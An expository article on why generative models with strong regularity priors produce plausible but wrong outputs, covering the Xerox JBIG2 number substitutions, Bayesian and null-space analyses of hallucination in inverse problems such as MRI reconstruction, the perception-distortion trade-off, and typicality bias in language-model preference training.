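# Plausible but wrong outputs from generative models with strong regularity priors

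## What makes an output plausible but wrong

A generative model is a machine-learning system that learns patterns from many examples and then produces new data with the same patterns, such as pictures, text, program code, protein structures or weather forecasts. Some uses leave the model free to invent, but many have a right answer, as when a hospital reconstructs a scan from a few measurements or a chemist asks for the shape of a particular molecule. In these cases, an output can look entirely normal and still be wrong. These errors tend to shift the output towards what is typical, which is why people miss them.

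### Copiers that changed numbers

Office copiers produced plausible but wrong output years before generative models were in common use. In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine, and the copy showed different floor areas. It labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. The false figures were sharp and neatly set. Kriesel (2013), in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, also described a cost table in which a 65 had become an 85. The error was noticed because figures in such a table normally rise from top to bottom, and these did not. On a test page of small printed digits, the copier changed many sixes into eights but reproduced the sixes around them correctly.

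The errors came from compression, not text recognition, which Kriesel had switched off. The copiers saved pages in JBIG2, a format for black-and-white images. To save space, a JBIG2 encoder can cut a page into small patches, group the ones that look alike, and store one patch per group to use in place of all the others. If the matching is too loose, the encoder can group a 6 with 8s, and the copy then shows an 8. This 8 is copied from elsewhere on the page, so it has the dent in its left side that a 6 lacks. A lossless variant also stores the difference between each patch and its replacement, which would have restored the 6, but Xerox seems to have left that step out.

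Xerox at first told customers that the factory settings were safe. Kriesel reproduced the fault at those settings, and on 12 August the company confirmed an eight-year-old bug. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed a patch. The patch could not repair old scans, because the files no longer contain the original shapes.

*The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025), which describes a newer image format, contrasts these errors with the obvious noise or blur that too much compression causes in JPEG, the usual format for photographs. Too much JBIG2 compression produces artefacts that are "not at all obvious".

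The copier did not use a generative model, but its compression method relied on the expectation that the marks on a printed page repeat a small stock of shapes. The compression works because this is nearly always true. The errors occurred where the method followed that expectation instead of what was printed. Kriesel discovered them from the size of a room in one case and the order of a column in the other, since nobody could have found them by inspecting the digits alone.

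### Expectation, appearance and truth

A *regularity prior* is a model's bias toward outputs that are symmetric, ordered, smooth or typical. Designers can build it in, or the model can learn it from data. An object has a *symmetry* when an operation such as reflecting it, rotating it or swapping two of its parts leaves it unchanged. *Typicality* is how closely an output resembles what is common in the training data or familiar to people.

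An output is *plausible* if it has the features that a reviewer checks in a quick look. It is *correct* if it matches the real object or does what the task requires when used. The *ground truth* is the real object or answer, when it is available for comparison. Plausible outputs are often correct, but neither property guarantees the other. For example, the 85 in Kriesel's cost table was plausible but incorrect, and an accurate photograph of a hand with six fingers is implausible even though it is correct. Software engineers similarly call a code change a *plausible patch* if it passes every available test, whether or not it is correct.

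### How a strong expectation outweighs weak evidence

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how expectation and evidence combine. Let x stand for the real object and y for the evidence:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

The left side is the *posterior*, the probability that the object is x given the evidence. It is proportional to the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the object is x, times the *prior*, the probability that the object is x before considering the evidence.

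Suppose 950 of 1,000 smudged digits are eights and 50 are sixes, and each has an 80% chance of looking like itself and a 20% chance of looking like the other digit. If one of them looks like a 6, likelihood times prior is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 for a true 6 and 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 for a true 8. Dividing each by their sum gives a 17% chance of a 6 and an 83% chance of an 8. The best single guess is therefore an 8, because the prior favours an 8 by nineteen to one, while the digit's appearance favours a 6 by only four to one.

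That guess is rational. A program that ignored the prior and read each smudge as the digit it most resembled would get 200 of the 1,000 digits wrong. A program that followed Bayes' rule and printed the more probable digit would print an 8 every time and get only 50 wrong. The prior is useful because it removes three-quarters of the errors.

But the remaining 50 errors are all sixes printed as eights, and they include every six in the batch. The program without a prior would have got 40 of them right. Each wrong output is a clean 8, identical to the 950 correct ones. If half the digits in a batch were sixes, the program with the prior would still print only eights, and its error rate would rise from 5% to 50%, compared with 20% for the program without a prior. A good prior is right in most cases, so its errors are concentrated in the unusual ones, and a high average score can hide them.

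Unlike this toy model, real models have priors over whole images or molecules, and often many different objects fit the evidence. The realistic objects that fit make up the feasible set. Many models also draw a sample from the posterior instead of returning the most probable answer, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In the toy example, a sampler would print a 6 for about one in six of the smudges that look like a 6.

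### Noise, visible artefacts and false details

Some errors in an output are much easier to notice than others. Random noise, such as grain in a dark photograph, hides detail without adding any that a viewer would mistake for real. Visible artefacts, such as the blocks in an over-compressed JPEG or a garbled hand in a generated picture, are false structure, but a viewer can usually tell that something went wrong. False details look right and carry meaning, and a viewer can detect them only by comparing the output with the real object or with something known about it.

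In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) compressed a photograph to almost exactly the same file size with JPEG and with HiFiC, which uses a generative network to rebuild the image. JPEG left a line of digits distorted and hard to read, while HiFiC left the digits clear but changed 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. Google's text-recognition software read the same false digits. The JPEG looked worse but was arguably safer, since its distortion discouraged anyone from relying on the number. Elsewhere in their test images, an 8 engraved on a camera lens became a 6, and arrow-shaped traffic lights became round, which changes what a driver may do.

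These errors are not rare. For *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression* (2025), Hofer and Böhme had three trained labellers compare 10,828 images compressed with neural networks against their originals. The labellers marked a change only if it affected the meaning of an object and a viewer would have no reason to expect it from the picture's visible quality. They marked 18,019 changes. About half the images had at least one at the lower quality setting, compared with about one in five at the higher setting, which keeps roughly three times as much data per pixel. The direction of this difference is consistent with Bayes' rule, since the output depends more on the prior when the evidence is weaker.

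These rates do not carry over to photographs in general, because the researchers had already removed images without people, signs, buildings or similar detail. On a shared set, the labellers agreed about whether an image contained such an error only 58% of the time. Generative decoding may make false details worse, but it is not their only source. One codec has no generative component in its decoder, yet 47% of its images had errors at the low setting. At the high setting its rate fell to 3%, well below the others, though its images also tended to keep more data.

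Researchers usually call false details of this kind *hallucinations*. Here the word means meaningful-looking content that the evidence does not support and that is false of the case at hand. A lucky guess is therefore not a hallucination, and neither is blur. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, give a close relative of this definition for inverse problems, the task of recovering an object from measurements that do not fully determine it. On their definition, the reconstruction procedure must have introduced or greatly amplified the content, the content must look meaningful, and it must be unfaithful to the real object in a way that the measurements do not justify. They then divide hallucinations by how an observer can find them:

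- *Type-I hallucinations* are visible artefacts or unstable structures that an observer can often identify from the output alone.
- *Type-II hallucinations* are details that look reasonable in isolation but are inconsistent with the ground truth.

Jin and colleagues study diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. In the solvers they examine, each step has two parts that mirror Bayes' rule. The prior part moves the image towards what the model has learned images look like, and the other part moves it back towards the measurements. The prior part can introduce hallucinated content, which stays in regions where the measurements contain too little information to correct it.

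Their experiments show that people can miss differences in faithfulness when they can't see the original image. Readers compared two reconstructions of each of 1,000 blurred faces, one from a standard method and one from a version designed to make the prior's contribution more stable. Without the original photograph, a majority of readers preferred one reconstruction in only 13 cases, split 7 to 6. With the original beside them, a majority had a preference in 29 cases, and the stabilised version won 25 to 4. Most pairs were still ties, so the study does not measure how common Type-II hallucinations are.

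The same paper reports a case in which the more accurate outputs scored as less typical. When the models had to fill in a large missing square of a face, the stabilised version came closer to the original photographs on average, and readers who could see the originals preferred it by 102 to 10. Yet it scored worse on FID, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones.

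### Which hallucinations damage scientific inference

How much harm a false detail does depends on what people conclude from it. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf, 2025) uses the example of a website that displays realistic pictures of cats made by a generative network. Someone who takes a picture for a portrait of a particular cat is mistaken, because that cat does not exist, but someone who takes it as a sample of what cats look like learns something true.

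Rathkopf accepts that generative models will always produce some hallucinations. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Models also tend to capture short-range patterns better than long-range ones, because neighbouring elements follow clearer rules. A model can therefore generate a protein whose fragments are all chemically sound but which folds into an unstable shape. Such errors are plausible partly because close inspection of any one part finds nothing wrong.

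Rathkopf denies that the harmful kind is inevitable. An error is a *corrosive hallucination* if and only if it is epistemically disruptive and resists anticipation. It is disruptive if it changes a conclusion or a decision and does not come from a deliberate simplification, such as a physicist's frictionless plane. It resists anticipation if nobody has a method for identifying the conditions that make it more or less likely. Errors that don't meet both conditions are harmless or manageable.

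This differs from a purely statistical approach, which treats an output as a hallucination when the model assigns it a very low probability. Rathkopf discusses a filter of this sort by Sumukh Aithal and colleagues, which removed 95% of the hallucinations in artificial test data. The objection is that the model may also assign a low probability to a real discovery, which the filter would then discard. A filter for improbable outputs would also let through a plausible error like the false 8 in the smudged-digit example, because that 8 is the most probable output.

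Rathkopf's main example of successful management is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting molecular structures. Its developers acknowledged that it may invent plausible structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. They penalised physically impossible arrangements during training, and the model attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction. Disordered stretches tend to get low scores, so a biologist knows not to read much into their predicted shape. Rathkopf grants that a model with a wrong structure could also have a wrong confidence score, but answers that high scores have matched later experiments remarkably well. That answer is reasonable for the kinds of molecule where the scores have been checked against experiments, but new kinds would need the same checks first.

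Under this definition, an error can stop being corrosive even if the error itself stays the same. The Xerox substitutions were disruptive from the start. Once Kriesel and others had traced them to pattern matching, anyone could prevent them in new scans by installing a patch, though old scans remained as doubtful as before.

Knowing that failures concentrate in unusual cases also lets a user anticipate them, but only weakly. In the smudged-digit example, the user can easily work out that every error is a 6, but can't find the errors from the output because every output is an 8. The user needs some other sign of which cases are unusual. AlphaFold's scores can provide one because biologists already know a good deal about disordered proteins. Rathkopf concedes that without comparable knowledge, it may be impossible to build a reliable procedure around a generative model.

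## How a prior fills in what the evidence leaves open

In the smudged-digit example, every smudge carried some evidence about the digit beneath it, and the prior outweighed that evidence. In many reconstruction problems, part of the object leaves no trace in the measurements at all, so the prior has nothing to outweigh. These inverse problems have the form

y = f(x) + e

where x is the object, y is the set of measurements and e is the noise. The function f is the *forward model*, which gives the measurements that the instrument would record from each possible object if there were no noise. Going from x to y is usually easy. Going back from y to x is hard when different objects produce the same y.

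### Two numbers and their total

Suppose the object is a pair of non-negative numbers, x1 and x2, and the instrument records only their total. It reads 10, without noise, and the true pair is (8, 2). A reconstruction method with a prior for symmetry might look for the pair that minimises

(x1 + x2 − 10)² + λ(x1 − x2)²

The first term penalises disagreement with the measurement, the second penalises asymmetry, and the positive number λ sets the strength of the prior. The method returns (5, 5), where both terms are zero. This answer fits the measurement exactly, but both numbers are wrong by 3.

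Weakening the prior does not change the answer here, as it eventually would have with the smudged digits. The method returns (5, 5) even if λ is one millionth of its original value, because every pair that adds up to 10 fits the measurement equally well and only the second term distinguishes between them. In terms of Bayes' rule, these pairs all have the same likelihood, so the prior alone determines which is most probable. A different prior gives a different answer with the same perfect fit. For example, a prior that favors zeros would give (10, 0) or (0, 10).

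### What the measurement fixes and what it leaves open

The total is a *linear* measurement, so doubling both numbers doubles the reading, and adding two pairs adds their readings. The *null space* of a linear measurement is the set of changes to an object that leave the reading unchanged. Here it contains every change of the form (t, −t), which adds t to one number and subtracts it from the other. Any pair is the sum of a measured part, which the reading determines, and a null-space part, which the reading leaves open.

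| Pair | Total | Measured part | Null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pair, (8, 2) | 10 | (5, 5) | (3, −3) |
| Symmetric answer, (5, 5) | 10 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Answer with a zero, (10, 0) | 10 | (5, 5) | (5, −5) |

The three pairs have the same measured part, so the error in each wrong answer lies entirely in the null space. For the symmetric answer, the error is (−3, 3).

Real instruments can have very large null spaces. An MRI scanner records a picture's spatial frequencies, which range from broad shading to fine stripes, and a fast scan skips many of them. The scan's null space contains every picture made up only of skipped frequencies. Adding one of these to the true picture does not change the recorded data.

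Some differences do affect an instrument's reading, but too weakly to be useful. Suppose a second instrument records one hundredth of x1 − x2, with noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. Without noise, it would read 0.06 for (8, 2) and 0 for (5, 5), and the two instruments together would determine the pair. But the noise can be larger than the 0.06 difference between those readings.

### How far apart the possible answers are

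The feasible set is the set of realistic objects that fit the measurements, so it depends on both the instrument and which objects count as realistic. If negative numbers counted as realistic, (1000, −990) would be feasible and the set would be unbounded. Since only non-negative numbers count, the set is the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Its *diameter*, the largest distance between any two of its members, is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.

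Any single answer must be at least half that distance, about 7.1, from one end of the segment. If it were closer than that to both ends, the ends would be less than 14.1 apart. Either end could be the true pair, so the worst-case error is at least about 7.1 whether the answer comes from a formula, a neural network or a human expert.

*On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version. The paper defines the *worst-case kernel size* ("kernel" is another name for the null space) as the largest distance between two realistic objects that could give the same measurements, allowing for noise. This is the diameter of the largest feasible set, or the limit that those diameters approach. The lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve is between half the kernel size and the full kernel size. The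 proof assumes that every feasible set is bounded and that the measure of distance meets mild technical conditions. It also covers nonlinear instruments and methods that return several answers.

Gottschling and colleagues also identify the method with the lowest worst-case error. It returns the point whose greatest distance from any feasible object is smallest, which in the example is (5, 5). The symmetric answer is therefore a sensible choice for someone who wants to limit the largest possible error, but that is no reason to believe the two numbers are equal.

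The central point does not have to be realistic either. If the only pairs that occurred were (8, 2) and (2, 8), the best worst-case answer would still be (5, 5), which never occurs. With pictures, the central point can be a blur between two sharp possibilities.

### Hallucination maps

Researchers can use the same split to find errors that a prior has introduced into a picture. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, developed this idea for tomography, which builds pictures of the inside of an object from indirect measurements. Their method applies to linear instruments. It produces a *hallucination map*, which is meant to isolate the differences between the reconstruction and the true object that come from the prior, whereas an ordinary error map shows every difference, including those caused by noise or an inaccurate forward model.

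The starting point is the *pseudoinverse*, a standard formula that recovers the measured part from the data and sets the null-space part to zero. Bhadra and colleagues use a truncated version, which also sets to zero any component that the instrument records too faintly to recover reliably. They treat these faint components as part of a "generalized" null space. They then define two maps:

- The *measurement-space map* is the measured part of the reconstruction minus the truncated pseudoinverse answer.
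- The *null-space map* is the null-space part of the reconstruction minus the null-space part of the true object. It is set to zero wherever the reconstruction's own null-space part is zero.

Anyone with the data and the forward model can compute the measurement-space map. The null-space map requires the ground truth, because the measurements contain no information about the null-space part. Researchers can use the null-space map on simulated data or fully measured objects, but a hospital can't use it to check a fast scan of a new patient.

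For the answer (10, 0), the null-space part is (5, −5) and the true one is (3, −3), so the map shows (2, −2). For (5, 5) the map is blank, even though the whole error lies in the null space. Bhadra and colleagues defined the map this way because they wanted an answer obtained without a prior, such as the pseudoinverse answer (5, 5), to have no hallucinations. They acknowledge that the pseudoinverse answer can still contain artefacts, since it leaves out the null-space part of the object. A blank map shows only that the method added nothing to the unmeasured part. It doesn't show that the answer is right or that a user can safely conclude that the two numbers are equal.

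To test the maps, the researchers simulated MRI scans that kept about a third of the frequency data, and added errors like those a faulty forward model might cause. They compared three reconstruction methods. One was a U-Net, a type of neural network, trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. The other two used no training images. One of these penalised variation between neighbouring pixels, and the other fitted an untrained network to the measurements. In one example, all three reconstructions contained the same false structure. It came from the simulated measurement errors and not from any prior, so it appeared on the ordinary error maps but not among the structures picked out from the null-space maps.

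The researchers then scored how closely each reconstruction matched the true image in the areas that the null-space maps highlighted, with 1 meaning identical. On new adult brains, the U-Net had a median score of 0.84, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for the other methods. On brain scans from a dataset of children who had epilepsy surgery, its score fell to 0.75, against 0.73 and 0.76, so the learned prior had lost almost all of its advantage. In one example, the U-Net drew distinct false structures that the other methods did not. Each test set had only 69 images, and the children's scans also came from different machines, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to anatomy.

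### Detail transfer

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extend the analysis to nonlinear instruments. They assume that the forward model is continuous, the set of realistic objects is bounded, and the noise is always below a limit ε. Most of their results concern methods with at least one of two desirable properties. A method is *realistic* if all its outputs belong to the set of realistic objects. It is *consistent* if applying the forward model to any of its outputs reproduces the measurements to within the noise limit.

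They define hallucination as *detail transfer*. Let x be the true object and d a detail that it lacks, such that x + d would also be realistic. A method transfers d to x if, given measurements of x, it returns x + d or something close to it. The detail can be a removal or an addition, so a missing tumour counts as well as an invented one. In the example, x is (8, 2), d is (−3, 3) and x + d is the symmetric answer.

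The formal definition uses a threshold η, called the size of the hallucination, and a chosen set of possible noise values. For every noise value in the set, the method's output must be within η of x + d and at least η away from x. The method must also return x + d exactly for at least one of these values. Suppose the reading of the total can be wrong by up to 1, and the method always splits the reading equally. Its outputs stay within about 0.71 of (5, 5) and at least about 4.24 away from (8, 2), so the method meets the definition for any η between those values.

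Iagaru and colleagues prove that a consistent method can transfer only details that change the noise-free measurements by at most 2ε, where ε is the noise limit. The bound is 2ε because the reading is within ε of what the true object would give without noise, and the output must match the reading to within ε. If ε is 1 and the true total is 10, a consistent method can't return a pair with a total of 13, but it can return any pair with a total of 10.

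The next theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for detail transfer. It assumes that the method is consistent, that its outputs are realistic for all noisy measurements of x, and that d is at least twice as long as η. Under these assumptions, the method transfers d to x if and only if, for the chosen measurements, at least one output is exactly x + d and every output is within η of x + d.

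These conditions also describe a method that performs very well when x + d is the true object. Both objects can produce the same measurements, so a method that succeeds on one will fail on the other. For example, (5, 5) and (8, 2) both give a reading of 10, so a method that always gets (5, 5) right must get (8, 2) wrong. The central step of the proof is that if an output is within η of x + d, and d is at least 2η long, the output must be at least η away from x. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) had already shown for linear instruments that too much accuracy on one image can cause a method to transfer that image's details to another.

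The theorem adds little to the definition mathematically, but researchers can use it to check whether a method would confuse two realistic objects with nearly the same measurements. They can do this without knowing what any particular patient's scan should have shown, but the check can't reveal which of the two objects was in the scanner.

The worst-case kernel size is also an upper limit on these errors, and on the size of any transferred detail, if the method is consistent and realistic for every possible measurement. The true object and the output then both belong to the same feasible set, so they can't be further apart than its diameter. In the example, if totals never exceed 10 and there is no noise, the limit is about 14.1, and a method that returned (10, 0) when the truth was (0, 10) would reach it.

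Researchers can use this limit as a guarantee only if they know every realistic object. A finite collection of examples gives only a lower bound on the diameter of a feasible set, because the collection may not include the most distant feasible object.

### When false details are unavoidable

The kernel size limits how bad hallucinations can get, and another theorem by Iagaru and colleagues shows when a method can't avoid them. It assumes that the method's outputs are realistic and that more than one object is feasible for the measurement in question. Let η be any positive number smaller than half the diameter of the feasible set. The method will transfer a detail of size η to at least one feasible object if either of these conditions holds:

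- It is *too stable*: one of its outputs for this measurement is within η of everything it returns when the measurement varies within the noise limit.
- It is consistent but *too concentrated*: all its outputs for this measurement are within η of one another.

A consistent method that returns a single answer always meets the second condition, because one answer has no spread. For example, if the true pair is (10, 0), the method that returns (5, 5) is wrong by about 7.1, so it transfers a detail of every size below that.

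The first condition has a consequence for training. Engineers sometimes add random noise to a network's training inputs to make its outputs steadier. Iagaru and colleagues point out that this does not protect against hallucinations, since steady outputs can still be consistently wrong. More noise in training may help in some cases, but it does so by making the network less accurate on particular objects.

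The researchers call the unavoidable details "small", but they mean small relative to the feasible set. If two very different anatomies are feasible, a detail nearly half as large as the difference between them could matter a great deal. But the theorem guarantees only that the method misreports some feasible object. That object may be extremely rare and need not be the one that was measured, so the theorem doesn't give a hallucination rate.

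The result also depends on how researchers measure distance. The error from a missing lesion can be tiny when averaged over a whole image, so Iagaru and colleagues measure differences within a region of interest. They leave it to experts in each field to decide what size of error matters. Most of their theorems assume that a method's outputs are realistic, and they acknowledge that there is no general way to verify this.

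A method can avoid the theorem's conclusion by returning a wide enough range of answers. If it returned the whole segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10), it would meet neither condition, and the user would see how little the reading had determined. Methods that draw random samples can approximate this if the samples cover the feasible set, but the benefit disappears if the user sees only one sample. A method can also avoid the conclusion by returning something unrealistic, such as a blur between two sharp possibilities. The blur is still an error, but the definition of detail transfer doesn't count it as a hallucination.

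### What agreement with the measurements can establish

A common way to check a reconstruction is to apply the forward model to it and compare the result with the measurements. The difference is the *residual*. In the example, this check rejects (6, 6), whose total is 12. But (8, 2), (5, 5) and (10, 0) all have a residual of zero, so the check can't distinguish the true pair from the other two.

If an output passes the check, any remaining error lies in the null space or is small enough to be mistaken for noise. Developers can also build the check into the method, forcing every output to match the data. Bhadra and colleagues note that this can remove the errors a prior causes in the measured part, without any knowledge of the true object. Null-space errors remain, and a residual can't reveal them. Jin and colleagues also point out that residuals do not directly measure whether the visible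 details match the truth.

Agreement with the measurements therefore doesn't establish a detail unless every feasible object has that detail. In the example, every feasible pair has a total of 10 and contains no number above 10, so the reading establishes both facts. Only one feasible pair has equal numbers, so the reading doesn't support the symmetry of (5, 5).

Outside knowledge can add to what the reading establishes. If a separate source showed that x1 was at least 6, the feasible set would shrink to the segment from (6, 4) to (10, 0). The first number would then certainly be the larger, although its exact value would still be unknown.

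### When more data or a better prior helps

More data and a better prior might solve this problem, depending on what kind of data is added and what the prior gets right.

More measurements of the same object can remove the ambiguity completely, but only if they capture something the old one missed. If a second instrument accurately measured x1 − x2 as 6, the only feasible pair would be (8, 2). Ten more readings of the total would reduce the effect of noise but leave every pair on the segment feasible. For a fast MRI scan, the equivalent of the second instrument is recording the skipped frequencies, which takes the time the fast scan was meant to save.

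A better prior can also solve the problem, but only under a strict condition. For linear instruments without noise, the measurements determine the object if and only if no two realistic objects differ by a member of the null space. Gottschling and colleagues connect this condition to compressed sensing, which recovers an object from few measurements by assuming it has a simple structure, such as mostly zero entries. They also describe a stronger condition that covers noise, the *robust null space property*. If it holds, the worst-case kernel size is at most a constant times the spread of the noise, so if that constant is moderate, small noise causes only small errors.

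If the first number in every pair were four times the second, a reading of 10 would imply (8, 2). If the two numbers were always equal, the same reading would imply (5, 5), and the symmetry prior, which fails on (8, 2), would reconstruct every pair perfectly. Iagaru and colleagues saw something similar with low-resolution images of handwritten digits. A network trained without noise made no visible hallucinations in 100 test images, because no two digits in the collection had identical low-resolution versions.

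Whether the condition holds depends on which objects really exist, not on what a model assumes. This is hard to check for learned methods because their developers usually don't specify the set of realistic objects. Gottschling and colleagues observe that such methods tend to reproduce their training examples accurately whether or not the condition holds for the wider set. If a training collection contained only equal pairs, the kernel size calculated from it would be zero. That would seem to guarantee perfect reconstruction, but the guarantee would fail for an unequal pair such as (8, 2).

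More training examples can correct an omission of this kind, but they do not add information about the object being measured. Suppose that 95% of the pairs that total 10 are (5, 5) and the other 5% are (8, 2), and that a model has learned these proportions perfectly. If it always returns (5, 5), its average error is only about 0.21, compared with about 3.5 if every split of 10 were equally common. But as with the smudged digits, all the error comes from the rare case, where the true pair is (8, 2) and the answer is wrong by 4.2.

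Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025) show in *Average Kernel Sizes* that the average error of any method on a collection of objects, including a neural network, is at least half the collection's average kernel size. The average kernel size is roughly the average distance between two objects drawn at random from those that share a measurement. In the example with 95% equal pairs, the lower bound is about 0.20, so the model's average error of 0.21 leaves almost no room for improvement.

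The bound depends only on the objects, the forward model, the noise and the chosen measure of error. Researchers can therefore estimate it before training a model, if they can find or generate sets of objects that share measurements. The bound may help explain why very different methods often reach similar error levels on the same benchmark. If a method is close to the bound, a larger network won't lower its average error much, but a different measurement could.

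## How training favours realistic and typical outputs

When many objects fit the same measurements, a model's training largely determines which one it returns. An image model trained only to minimise average error tends to produce a blurred compromise between the possible images. Rewarding realism as well makes the images sharp, but usually increases the average error. Language models similarly learn to favour typical text when developers train them on people's choices between answers, because people tend to choose familiar text.

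### The cost of a realistic answer

Suppose the object is a single number X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An instrument records Y = X + W, where W is independent noise with the same distribution. By Bayes' rule, the posterior distribution of X given Y is normal, with mean Y/2 and variance 0.5. If the instrument reads 2, for example, the posterior is centred on 1.

The *posterior mean* is the average of all the possible objects, weighted by their probability. No other method has a lower mean squared error, which here equals the posterior variance, 0.5. But its outputs vary too little. Y has a variance of 2, so the posterior mean, Y/2, has a variance of 0.5, half that of the true numbers. In a picture, this missing variation appears as blur.

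A *posterior sample* is a random draw from the posterior. These draws have the right variance, but their mean squared error is 1.0 because the true number and the sample each vary around the posterior mean with a variance of 0.5, and the two variances add up.

| Method | Output when Y = 2 | Variance of all outputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, Y/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stretched mean, Y/√2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.59 |
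| Posterior sample | Random, centred on 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Random number that ignores Y | Random, centred on 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The outputs of the last three methods have exactly the same distribution as the real data, so a reviewer who saw only the outputs could not tell them from real data, even though one method ignores the measurement. Realism in this sense describes a whole collection of outputs, and it doesn't establish that any one of them matches the object it is meant to represent.

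### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the conflict between accuracy and realism is general. *Distortion* is the average difference between an output and the original. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the distribution of outputs matches that of real images. If the match is perfect, even the best possible observer can only guess whether an image is real. For each permitted level of distortion D, the best attainable realism is

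P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here X is the original and X̂ is the output. The function Δ measures the difference between them, and d measures the difference between their distributions, so a lower P means more realistic outputs. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as the permitted distortion D grows. They also prove that, under a mild condition on d, the curve is convex, so the trade-off is most severe at its two ends. For example, if a method's outputs are already almost perfectly realistic, making them slightly more realistic adds a lot of error.

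The theorem applies to every measure of distortion, though the trade-off tends to be milder for measures that compare the content of images. It constrains only methods already close to the limit, so a poor method can become both more accurate and more realistic.

For squared error, perfect realism never has to cost more than twice the minimum. A posterior sample costs exactly twice, but the stretched mean in the table is cheaper. Freirich and colleagues worked out the exact cost in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021), and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives their formula as

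D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the lowest possible mean squared error, and P is the permitted Wasserstein-2 distance between the two distributions. P* is that distance for the posterior mean. In the example, D* is 0.5 and P* is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. Perfect realism therefore requires a mean squared error of at least 0.5 + 0.29², or about 0.59, which the stretched mean achieves.

Returning the single most probable object avoids blur but distorts the collection of outputs in another way, as when it turned every smudged 6 into an 8. Blau and Michaeli show a similar effect with noisy versions of pictures from a set of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks. As the noise increased, the most probable answer was more often a blank. Only one picture in eleven was blank, but the blanks were identical, so a blank was far more probable than any particular drawing of a digit.

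Developers can choose how to trade accuracy against realism by adjusting the training objective. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator alongside a second network that learns to tell the generator's outputs from real images. For image restoration, developers can train the generator to minimise distortion plus λ times a penalty for unrealistic outputs. In Blau and Michaeli's tests on noisy digits, raising λ gradually changed the outputs from blurred and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

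They also compared 16 published methods for enlarging photographs fourfold. None had both the lowest distortion and the best realism score, and among the methods that came closest to combining the two, the more realistic ones were less accurate. The most realistic methods had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate, about the increase expected from posterior sampling. The realism scores came from an automatic measure, and the comparison shows only what these 16 methods achieved. The theorem is the reason to think that some combinations of low distortion and high realism will remain out of reach for better methods.

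A user may also want a restored image for a further task, such as recognising an object in it. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) proves that distortion, lack of realism and a classifier's error rate on the restored image can't all be minimised at once. A restored image can therefore look real, or be close to the original on average, without being the best one for the task.

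### Realism for each measurement

The stretched mean's outputs are realistic only as a collection. It returns 1.41 every time the instrument reads 2, but the real numbers behind that reading are spread around 1. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard. For each measurement, the outputs should have the same distribution as the real objects that could have produced it. Only posterior sampling meets this standard perfectly, so perfect realism in the example now means accepting the full error of 1.0.

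Their theorem concerns uncertainty, which they measure by the *entropy power* of the error for a given measurement. Entropy power describes how widely the possible errors are spread, and for a single normally distributed number it equals the variance. The *inherent uncertainty* of a problem, N(X|Y), is the entropy power of the object itself once the measurement is known. It is 0.5 in the example, and no method can have less uncertainty than this. Let U(P) be the lowest uncertainty a method can have if its outputs differ from perfect realism by at most P. Cohen and colleagues prove that

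U(P) ≥ η(P) × N(X|Y)

The factor η(P) is 2 when realism is perfect and falls towards 1 as the permitted difference grows. Perfect realism therefore requires accepting at least twice the inherent uncertainty, and exactly twice if the objects follow a normal distribution.

The researchers also conclude that the trade-off is more severe for objects with many dimensions, such as images with many pixels. By their formula, a permitted difference of 0.1 lowers the factor to about 1.40 for a single number, but only to about 1.91 for an object made up of 100 numbers. Part of this contrast arises because their measure of difference adds up across independent components, so a total of 0.1 is a much stricter limit when spread across 100 numbers.

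Entropy power measures the spread of the errors, not their size, so a method can have low uncertainty in this sense and still be inaccurate. A method that always returned Y/2 + 100 would have the minimum uncertainty of 0.5, since its outputs never vary for a given reading. Similarly, a false detail that a network draws the same way every time doesn't raise the uncertainty. Uncertainty is tied to accuracy for unbiased methods, whose mean squared error per dimension can't be lower than their uncertainty.

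Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on two image tasks: super-resolution, in which a range of methods enlarged photographs fourfold, and inpainting, in which diffusion models filled in missing regions. No method in either task combined high realism scores with low uncertainty. Near that limit, small gains in realism came with large increases in uncertainty, and uncertainty generally rose with distortion.

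These results fit the theorem, but they are indirect. The researchers could not compute the uncertainty exactly, so they used an upper bound based on how the errors varied. Their realism scores came from automatic image-quality models and don't measure whether the outputs have the right distribution for each measurement. Example pictures show more hallucinations in the more realistic outputs, but the main measurements are of the spread of errors, not the number of false details.

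### Typicality bias in human preferences

A *base model* is a language model that has learned only to predict text from a very large collection. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant using example answers and, often, people's choices between pairs of answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that these choices show a *typicality bias*, meaning that people tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and more readily believe text that is easy to read.

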